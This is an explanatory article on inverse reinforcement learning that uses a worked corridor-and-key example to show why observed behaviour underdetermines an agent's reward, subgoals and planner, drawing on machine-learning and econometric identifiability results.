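# Inferring an agent's subgoals from its behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, and why the answer is underdetermined

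## What is being inferred, and from what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour and a model of its environment. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions, and the observer treats the agent as if it were maximising the sum of those numbers over time, with later ones counting for less. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer instead supplies the rewards, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The agent in IRL can be a driver choosing a route, an animal, a robot or a trained neural network. Control engineers, economists and psychologists work on versions of the same problem under other names. They all face the obstacle that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

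### A corridor with a key

One example is enough to define the terms, and it is small enough to do the sums by hand.

```
        K
1   2   3   4   5
```

Cells 1 to 5 lie in a row, with an exit at cell 5. A side cell, K, is above cell 3 and holds a key, which the agent picks up when it enters. The agent can go left, right, up or down, or stay. Moves always work, except that a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. An observer watches one walk (1, 2, 3, K, 3, 4, 5) and tries to infer from it what the agent wanted.

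The usual formal description of such a setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′; in the corridor, each of these is 0 or 1. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

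A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The action value is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

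An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state by choosing an action with the largest Q(s, a) in each state s. V(s) therefore equals that largest Q(s, a), an equality known as Bellman's equation.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in cell 5 and nothing anywhere else. Staying in cell 5 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Each step away from cell 5 multiplies that value by 0.9, which gives 9 at cell 4, 8.1 at cell 3, 7.29 at cell 2 and at K, and 6.561 at cell 1. At cell 3, going right is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and going up is worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561, so an optimal agent with this reward never enters K.

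In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, has either the agent's whole policy or a record of the agent's behaviour, and must infer the reward r. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates this into recovering the policy from behaviour and recovering the reward from the policy. The first step is ordinary statistics, because the frequency with which the agent takes each action in a state converges to the true probability given enough visits to that state. The second step is the hard one, and observing more behaviour doesn't make it easier.

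Even estimating the policy by counting actions requires an assumption about what the agent can remember, before any reward is considered. The agent was in cell 3 twice and went up once and right once, so the estimated policy there gives each action a probability of one half. A fixed rule of one action per cell could not have produced this walk, because it would have sent the agent back up to K every time. Either the agent chooses at random in cell 3, or the state includes more than the cell. If the state also records whether the agent holds the key, the two visits are in different states, and a single rule (up without the key, right with it) produces everything the observer saw. Economists routinely make a similar assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that their models assume the decision maker sees more of the state than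 the researcher does, so a definite choice looks random to the researcher.

### Where the problem came from

The question is older than machine learning. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and a system's constraints and, in some simple cases, worked back to the criterion functions that would lead to that policy. A year later Rudolf Kalman posed the version that control theorists remember, which concerns linear systems with quadratic costs. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) describes the first half of Kalman's problem as finding the conditions under which a feedback rule that keeps such a system stable is optimal for some quadratic cost. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, including Thomas Sargent, who studied wages through the changing demand for labour.

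Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and he and Andrew Ng followed it with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and gave three algorithms for picking one out. Two of them need the entire policy. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is what an observer normally has. They also named two motives, which call for rather different things from the answer. One was apprenticeship, in which a machine could acquire a skill by learning what an expert's behaviour is for. The other was scientific, to find out what reward function a natural system is optimising.

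### What the agent might have wanted

The agent ended up at the exit, so the simplest reading of the walk is that it wanted the exit. But the direct route takes four moves and the agent used six, so this reading must also explain the extra moves, most obviously as a mistake at cell 3. Under the exit-only reward, the wrong turn reduced the return by 1.539 from a possible 8.1, or about a fifth, which makes it a noticeable mistake but not an absurd one.

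The agent may instead have wanted the key and then the exit. Or it may have set out only for the key and decided to leave after getting it. It may also have wanted to inspect every cell, since the walk visits them all and no shorter walk from cell 1 does so.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards one destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand and be heading to her next destination. Baker and colleagues modelled these possibilities as a single goal pursued noisily, a goal that can change along the way, and a subgoal on the way to a final goal. They then compared the models with the judgments of people who watched animated agents move through mazes. In the first experiment, with 16 participants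 and 99 clips, the changing-goal model matched people's ratings best.

The word "subgoal" is close in meaning to "final goal" and "instrumental goal". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves something else. The key could be either, and the arithmetic shows that the walk provides little evidence about which.

Suppose the exit gives a reward of 1 per step only to an agent that holds the key. For an agent that reaches cell 3 without the key, going up is worth 6.561 and going right 5.314, so the optimal agent fetches the key only as a means to the exit reward. Now suppose the exit gives its reward with or without the key, but picking up the key earns a one-off bonus. Any bonus above 1.539 makes the detour optimal, and this agent fetches the key as an end in itself. Both agents take exactly the observed walk. A subgoal is an intermediate state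 or local reward that explains one stretch of behaviour. "Reach K" explains the first three moves whether the key is a means, an end or a passing whim. Methods that divide behaviour into subgoals return this kind of local explanation, which doesn't show why the agent pursued the subgoal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like the corridor on a real system. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, moved through small text-based grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally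 short routes, one of which passed the key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. An observer who saw only the locked-door runs would have confidently concluded that the key was an instrumental goal. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions did not always override this association.

### Three uses of an inferred goal

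How much this matters depends on how the observer plans to use the inferred goal. People use inferred goals for at least three purposes, and evidence that is ample for one can be nearly useless for another.

Some people infer a goal in order to predict what the agent will do. If the environment will stay as it is, they hardly need a goal, since they can copy the observed policy, which is called imitation learning. The reward becomes useful when the environment changes. Suppose the key moves from above cell 3 to above cell 2. A copy of the old policy still tries to go up at cell 3 and bumps into a wall. An agent that wants the key turns off at cell 2, while one that wanted only the exit, and went up by mistake, will mostly walk straight through. Cao and colleagues stress that predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires the specific reward the agent faces, not just any reward that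 fits the observed behaviour. They borrow the point from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that people's decision rules change when economic policy does. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation over the years that past data could not show what a lower rate would do. Researchers therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the same buyers would behave under other rates.

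An inferred goal can be used to predict an agent's behaviour if the agent acts as if it had that goal, even if it does not. The largest published application of IRL, according to Rawat and Rust, fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This result does not require drivers to represent those parameters in their minds. Prediction from behaviour still has limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a model of the world guides the agent, and derives bounds on what can be inferred from behavioural data alone about how the agent will act in new environments.

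Others want a compact description. "One point per step in cell 5" is shorter than a table of what the agent does in each cell, and it would stay just as short if the corridor had a thousand cells. A goal in this sense is a summary, which can be better or worse, but there is no hidden fact that would make it correct. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that attributing a goal only ever measures how well a formal model fits the system it models. Part of their case is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The corridor agent may likewise want this key, any key, or whatever happens to be in K. Someone writing a summary can choose whichever of these is most convenient.

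Some people want goal inference to support a claim about what inside the system produces the behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe their method as inferring the mental states that caused an agent's actions. Yet the agents in their first experiment were small circles following paths that the experimenters had laid out. The circles had no goals, but participants still attributed goals to them in an orderly way, and the model fit those judgments well. Goal inference returns a goal whether or not the system has one, so a good fit cannot by itself support a claim about mechanism.

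Evidence from inside the system could support a claim about its goals. Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to decode, from a language model's activations, where it represented itself and the goal square on a grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. An observer who saw only the behaviour would have attributed those moves to a weak or changing goal, but an imprecise internal map explains them equally well. This evidence is only correlational, because altering the activations did not reliably change what the model did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that several attributions of beliefs and goals can yield identical predictions, and that there may be no fact about which of them the system really has. Observers of language models also lack an agreed list of drives to start from, such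 as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating in animals.

### Persistent goals

Saying that a system has a persistent goal is a claim of this third kind. It means that the system itself keeps the goal and acts on it across time, contexts and changes of means. The classic formal treatment is Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), which specifies when an agent may drop its goals. On their definition, an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes that it is not true yet, and will not give the goal up until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a framework for judging whether AI systems keep a stable identity, is more lenient. It requires a system to sustain its objectives through the disturbances of a conversation until completion, revision or expiry, so a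 goal that the system reconsiders and amends can still count.

Neither definition mentions a length of time. If the corridor agent was after the key, it had that goal for three moves and dropped it on entering K because it had succeeded. By Cohen and Levesque's standard, that could still be a persistent goal. Another agent might head for the exit for hundreds of steps, then give up that goal at the first obstacle. The two agents differ in what they would have done if someone had blocked the way to K or moved the key, and neither of those things happened in the observed walk.

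## Why behaviour does not fix the reward

Suppose the observer watches the corridor agent start from every cell until they know its whole policy. Suppose they also know its planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Real observers don't know the planner, and a wrong guess about it causes further errors. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of this kind would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set. That set, called the feasible reward set, contains every reward function consistent with the observed policy under the chosen assumptions, and it is large even when the observer knows both the policy and the planner.

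### A perfectly optimal agent

Some of the ambiguity is trivial when the planner always picks the best action. If a reward R explains the behaviour, so does αR + c, for any positive number α and any constant c. Adding 1 to the reward in every cell raises the value of every cell by 10, so it doesn't change how any two moves compare. Multiplying every reward by 100 is like counting in cents instead of dollars. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such changes make no difference in any environment, and argue that they are superficial. They regard the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same incentives in different units.

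A constant reward is harder to deal with, because an agent with the same reward everywhere is indifferent between all policies and might do anything, including exactly what the observer saw. No experiment can rule this out. Amin and Singh therefore require an IRL method to recover the reward, up to units, only if it is not constant, and allow the method to return anything otherwise.

The rest of the ambiguity isn't a matter of units. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called it degeneracy, and they found the exact condition for a reward to belong to the feasible set. Take rewards that depend only on the state and write them as a column R with one entry per state. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for state s holds the transition probabilities under the agent's own action there, and let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that always takes action a. The value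 of following the policy satisfies V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The agent collects R(s) whatever it does in s, so its action matters only through where it goes next. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when no other action leads somewhere better on average, that is, when P_πV is at least as large as P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives

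(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

These inequalities are linear in R, so a computer can check them easily, and any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The indifferent agent's reward, R = 0, always satisfies them.

If a corridor agent always takes the shortest route to the exit and stays there, the inequalities only put the values in order: V(1) ≤ V(2) ≤ V(3) ≤ V(4) ≤ V(5), and V(K) ≤ V(3). Any six numbers in that order give a reward function that fits the behaviour, because R(s) is V(s) minus 0.9 times the value of the next cell on the route. For example, values of 7.776, 8.64, 9.6, 9.8 and 10 for cells 1 to 5, and 8.64 for K, give rewards of 0.78 in cell 3, 0.8 in cell 4, 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. An agent with these rewards behaves exactly like one rewarded only at the exit, even though cells 3 and 4 are rewarded nearly as much as the exit.

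The inequalities rule out any reward function that gives another cell a higher reward than cell 5, because the agent could stay in any cell it liked. The observer learns little else about the rewards of the other cells.

If the reward can also depend on the action, even that much can no longer be inferred. Any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Cao and colleagues mention a version in which the reward for the observed action can be any positive number in each state, but this can fail when the rewards differ between states. If the observed action earned 1,000 in cell 1 and 1 elsewhere, an agent in cell 2 would turn back for the 1,000 instead of taking the observed action.

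### An agent that makes mistakes

A perfect agent shows only which action is best. An agent that sometimes errs also shows by how much, because it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The standard way to model this is to give the agent a bonus for randomness. The entropy of a policy in state s is H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summing over actions. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing there and highest if all actions are equally likely. An entropy-regularised agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) + λH(s), where λ is a positive number that sets how much randomness is worth. Its policy is

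π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), where V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

Q is defined as before, except that V now includes the entropy bonuses. Such an agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that its probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use that term only for an agent that applies the exponential rule to ordinary action values, without the bonuses.

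The policy now contains numbers as well as rankings. If the agent in cell 3 goes right four times as often as up, then going right is worth λ log 4, or about 1.39λ, more than going up. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would make the agent more decisive, so the scale of the reward is no longer free, though only because the observer knows λ. (Multiply both by 100 and the policy stays as it was.)

It would be natural to expect this much information to pin down the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that it does not. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with v as its value function:

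r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

No other reward produces this policy. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If we write Q(s, a) as r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), set V = v and solve for r, we get the formula for r above.

It remains to check that an agent with this reward really has v as its value function. Call its actual value function V, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s)) / λ be the discrepancy. Putting the reward into the equation for V and simplifying gives

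exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of terms no larger than exp(γ max g). In the state where g is largest, this gives max g ≤ γ max g, and since γ is less than 1, max g cannot be positive. The same argument in the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the formula for the policy returns the π the observer saw. Cao and colleagues prove this slightly differently, using Jensen's inequality.

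The proof holds for any v. An agent judges an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, and the observer sees only how these totals compare within each state. The observer can therefore shift any amount between reward and value as long as those comparisons stay the same.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy determines only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one v(s) for each state. The corridor has six cells and five actions, so the reward has 30 numbers, the policy determines 24, and six remain free. One of the six is harmless, since adding a constant to v only adds a constant to the reward. The other five change the reward by more than a constant.

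The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-policy reward to represent the whole set. Every cell has the same value under this reward, so an agent has no reason to look ahead, but it behaves exactly like an agent planning a route from cell 1 to an exit four moves away.

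The ambiguity can remain even when a method's error provably shrinks with more data. For rewards that are linear in a set of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted squared error in the estimated parameters shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observed trajectories. The error is weighted by the curvature of the function that the method minimises. That function is flat in any direction that leaves behaviour unchanged, so errors in those directions add nothing to the weighted error, however large they are.

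### Potential shaping in the corridor

What do two rewards in the same feasible set have in common? Write the formula once with v₁ and once with v₂, and subtract. The policy terms cancel, which leaves

r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ = v₁ − v₂.

A change of this form is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and two co-authors showed in 1999 that shaping does not change which policies are optimal, and engineers use it to give learning agents hints without altering the task. Kang (2026) states in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, for entropy-regularised agents, two rewards yield the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

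If cell 3 has a potential of 1 and every other cell has a potential of 0, entering cell 3 adds 0.9 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 1. The extra rewards along the walk from the previous section are as follows.

| Move | Extra reward | Discount | Discounted extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | +0.9 | 0.9 | +0.81 |
| 3 → K | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| K → 3 | +0.9 | 0.729 | +0.6561 |
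| 3 → 4 | −1 | 0.6561 | −0.6561 |
| 4 → 5 | 0 | 0.59049 | 0 |

The gains and losses from each visit to cell 3 cancel out. Staying longer doesn't help, because the agent loses 0.1 for each step it stays, and if it never left it would slowly lose all of the 0.9 it gained by entering. Only walks that begin in cell 3 have a different total, and they all lose 1 whatever the agent does next, so the loss can't affect its choices.

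A peak in a recovered reward need not be a subgoal. Suppose that an IRL algorithm returns the exit reward plus this shaping, and the observer plots the reward for arriving in each cell. The plot has a peak at cell 3. If the potential there were 10 instead of 1, arriving would give a reward of 9, compared with 1 per step at the exit, and the plot would look like strong evidence of a subgoal in the middle of the corridor. The plot wouldn't show the penalty of 10 for leaving. The algorithm could just as well have put the peak at cell 2 or at K, or flattened a peak that was really there.

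Shaping can also change the kind of goal the agent seems to have. Suppose the state records whether the agent holds the key, and picking it up earns a one-off bonus of 1.8. If every state in which the agent holds the key has a potential of −2, picking up the key now earns 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, and every later step earns 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. A bonus for getting the key is therefore equivalent to a small reward at every step for having it, and no observation of this agent in this corridor could show whether its goal was to get the key or to have it.

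Behaviour does fix some comparisons between walks. If two walks start in the same state and end in the same state after the same number of steps, shaping changes their discounted totals by the same amount, so the difference between them is the same under every reward in the feasible set. For example, suppose there is no key and the state is just the cell. The agent in cell 3 goes up with probability 0.3 and stays with probability 0.1, and from K it comes back down with probability 0.5. Then the round trip from cell 3 to K and back earns log 0.3 + 0.9 log 0.5 − 1.9 log 0.1, or about 2.55 (times λ), more than waiting in cell 3 for two steps. When the state includes the key, the two walks end in different states, one with the key and one without, so behaviour no longer fixes the difference.

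### Rewards that depend on the state alone

A potential at cell 3 subtracts 1 from the reward for leaving the cell and 0.1 from the reward for staying, so the shaped reward depends on the action. An observer who assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's location can rule out this shaped reward.

The assumption removes much of the ambiguity. Shaping must now add the same amount for every action in a state, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same whichever action the agent takes. When moves always work, any two cells that the agent could reach in one step from the same cell must have equal potentials. Cao and colleagues call such cells linked, and extend the term to cells joined by a chain of links. The corridor agent can reach cells 1 and 2 from cell 1, cells 1, 2 and 3 from cell 2, and so on, so all the cells are linked. The potential must therefore be constant,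 and the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant.

This depends on small details of the environment. Suppose that every action had to take the agent to a neighbouring cell. It would then always alternate between the group of cells 1, 3 and 5 and the group of cells 2, 4 and K. Adding 0.9 to the reward in cells 1, 3 and 5 and subtracting 1 in cells 2, 4 and K would not change its behaviour, but a side cell the agent was indifferent to would now look like one it dislikes. If the agent can bump into even one wall and stay where it is, it no longer has to alternate, and the problem disappears.

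The assumption may also be false, and the observer can sometimes detect this. A state-only reward in the corridor has six numbers and has to account for 24, so most policies don't fit any state-only reward exactly. Under such a reward, the odds of going right rather than staying in cell 3 depend only on V(4) − V(3). The odds of staying rather than going left in cell 4 depend on the same difference, so the two odds must be equal. If the effort of each move lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, the two odds differ. When no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the value function by least squares, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

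Passing the test doesn't prove that the reward is state-only, because any policy that a state-only reward explains is also explained by all the shaped, action-dependent versions of that reward. Even if the assumption is true, someone observing a perfect agent still can't identify the reward, since the rewards of 0.78, 0.8 and 1 in the earlier example were already state-only.

### When the ambiguity matters

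Skalse and Abate give an exact test of whether the ambiguity matters for a given use of the reward. They treat a source of data as a function f from reward functions to data. Rewards that f maps to the same data form a group, and no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. The groups depend on the source: those for an entropy-regularised policy are smaller than those for an optimal policy, and people's comparisons of whole trajectories would produce different groups. Skalse and Abate also treat the use of a reward as a function, g, from reward functions to whatever the user wants to compute. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

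Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity causes no trouble for a user who wants a good policy in the environment where the observer watched the agent. This holds for all three standard planners (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised). They find no such guarantee for a new environment.

The corridor shows how transfer can fail. In the original layout, going right from cell 2 always led to cell 3, so the observer could attach the extra 0.9 either to the action of going right or to the arrival in cell 3. Suppose a wall now separates cell 2 from cell 3, and a new passage leads left from cell 1 to the exit. An agent in cell 2 that wants the exit can reach it in two moves, which is worth 8.1, so it goes left. But if the observer attached the 0.9 to the action, the recovered reward gives 0.9 for every attempt to go right from cell 2, even when the wall blocks it. Pushing against the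 wall forever is worth 9, so the observer predicts that the agent will do that.

If the observer had attached the 0.9 to the arrival, the prediction would have been correct. Skalse and Abate let the reward of a step depend on the next state for this sort of reason. A reward on actions and a reward on arrivals can be equivalent under one set of transition probabilities but not under another. Watching the agent under other dynamics, or with other discount factors, can narrow the set of rewards that fit its behaviour.

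The problem is worse for finding subgoals. If a subgoal means a peak in the reward, rewards in the same group have subgoals in different places, even in the original corridor. More elaborate processing can't fix this. Skalse and Abate prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity, so a method that infers subgoals from the policy alone can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy. It can still return a unique answer, but only by using its own assumptions to choose among those rewards.

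### The same result in econometrics

Economists had reached much the same conclusion by 2002. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe a person who repeatedly picks one of several alternatives, such as whether to stay in a job or retire. The utility of each alternative has a part that depends on the observed state, plus a random shock that the person sees but the researcher does not. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a standard Gumbel distribution with mean zero, this model is equivalent to the entropy-regularised model with λ = 1. The economist's agent picks the best alternative given its shocks, while the machine-learning agent deliberately randomises, but nobody could tell from a record of states and actions which of the two produced it.

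John Rust had already shown that these models are not identified in general. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out the degree of underidentification. If we fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the current and future preferences for one reference alternative, exactly one set of current utilities for the other alternatives fits the data. Different assumptions about these give another set that fits equally well. An unknown utility for the reference alternative in every state adds one free number per state, as in the counting argument above. The discount factor and the shock distribution are further unknowns here, whereas Cao and colleagues take the discount factor and λ as known.

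Magnac and Thesmar contrast this with one-off choices, where the data fix the difference in utility between two alternatives. With repeated choices, the data don't fix even that difference, because a person may pick an alternative for what it leads to. Magnac and Thesmar also cite Charles Manski's observation that a model of someone with no concern for the future can reproduce the choices in any dynamic model. The reward in that model is the log-policy reward, v = 0. Knowing the shock distribution isn't enough to identify the model. According to *Identification of discrete choice dynamic programming models with nonparametric distribution of unobservables*, the lesson of Magnac and Thesmar's paper is that the researcher still has to assume the utility of one of the choices.

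Economists usually normalise by assuming a value, often zero, for the utility of one action in each state and estimating everything else relative to it. Kang calls this the anchor action and proves that fixing its reward makes the rest of the reward identifiable. In the corridor, with λ = 1 and a reward of zero for the anchor action, "stay", the formula for the reward becomes 0 = log π(stay | s) + V(s) − 0.9V(s). So V(s) is −10 log π(stay | s), and the formula then gives the other rewards.

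If an agent's true reward is 1 per step at the exit, the normalised reward is 9 for arriving at the exit, 0 for staying there and −9 for leaving. The normalised reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but read literally, it means that the agent enjoys arriving and gets nothing from being there. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is fair for behaviour in the existing corridor, but once someone uses the reward to predict behaviour under new dynamics, the anchor becomes a claim about the agent and needs support. Sometimes there is support, as in Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, where the anchor action was replacing the engine and the model's specification included the cost of a new one.

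The two literatures appear to disagree about whether a known deadline helps. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and co-authors, consider an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, with an unchanging reward and a known payoff at the end. On the last step, only the immediate reward and that payoff matter, so the agent's choices show how the immediate rewards compare. Earlier steps then show how the states compare. If the agent can move around freely enough, this recovers the reward up to a constant. For an agent starting in cell 1 of the corridor, a deadline of five steps would be enough. Magnac and Thesmar, however, find that a terminal date adds no identifying power.

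Both results are right because they make different assumptions about whether the agent's utilities change over time. Magnac and Thesmar let utilities change between periods, so each period adds new unknowns and requires a new assumption about the reference alternative. The deadline helps Cao and colleagues only because they assume that the agent's reward function is the same at every step.

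## Choosing a model of how the agent plans

Even an observer who knows how the agent plans can only narrow the reward to a set of possibilities. If the agent may plan badly, its behaviour is ambiguous in a second way. The detour to K could mean that the agent wanted the key, or that it wanted only the exit and is poor at finding routes. No amount of behaviour can show which explanation is right unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

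### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, so more observation would add no information. The planner p can be any function from rewards to policies, and it represents all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer has to find the pair (p, R) that correctly describes the agent.

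Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. For any R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, so (p, R) is compatible. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, even one for staying away from the exit.

In the corridor, let the state record whether the agent holds the key, so that one fixed rule produces the observed walk. All of these pairs produce that rule:

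| Planner | Reward | Why the agent goes up at cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 per step at the exit, and a bonus of 2 for the key | The key is worth the detour |
| Optimal, except for a wrong turn at cell 3 | 1 per step at the exit | It makes a mistake |
| Follows this route whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | It would go up anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in the rule, 0 for any other | Going up is exactly what it wants |
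| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in the rule, 0 for any other | Going up is what it wants least |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The fourth does not need an odd planner, because its reward is the one that makes any fixed rule optimal. In the fifth, the agent dislikes everything it does.

Whether the detour was a mistake also depends on the pair. The agent loses nothing by it in the first pair and 1.539 in the second, while in the fifth every move is the worst one available. Since the behaviour is the same in every pair, calling the detour a mistake is part of the interpretation, and the observer can't use it as evidence for any interpretation.

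This matters most to a helper, someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Regret measures how far the helper's policy falls short of the best possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour gives a regret of at least half the largest possible.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

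The degenerate pairs seem contrived, and people usually reject such explanations by appealing to Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

Adding one line that applies the planner to the reward turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Adding a line or two to that shortest program is enough to build a planner that ignores its input and returns π, or a reward of 1 for whatever π does. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as any compatible pair can be.

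The reward can also be reversed without changing the policy or making the program much longer. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the program needs only two extra minus signs. An agent that wants to reach the exit and plans well is therefore about as simple to describe as one that wants to avoid the exit but plans against its own goal.

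These results depend on the choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the code for the true pair is "0". The proofs assume that the language can express a few basic operations briefly. This assumption is hard to object to.

The proofs establish that the pairs are tied, or nearly tied, in simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for humans the sensible pair is more complex than the alternatives. Their main argument is that a sensible account of a person's biases needs a great deal of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and a full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The argument is plausible for humans but much weaker for simple agents.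 In a corridor of a thousand cells, "plans optimally and wants the exit" is about as short as "always goes right". Even a tie, though, means that an observer can't use simplicity to choose between the pairs.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. If complexity includes running time as well as length, degenerate pairs still have close to the lowest complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but it would still allow mixtures, such as an agent that ignores its reward in half the cells and is greedy in the rest.

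Watching the agent in more environments doesn't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R) either, because both pairs give the same behaviour in every environment. If the key moves to above cell 2, an agent that hates keys and always picks its worst option will go there, just like one that wants the key. Well-chosen new environments can narrow down the reward a good deal when the agent is known to be optimal.

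### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and failings all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a small number will be enough.

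Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The first was that the observer already knows what the agent wants in some tasks. The observer learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the reward in others. The second was that the agent is close to optimal. This method trains a planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour. Both methods also assume that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks.

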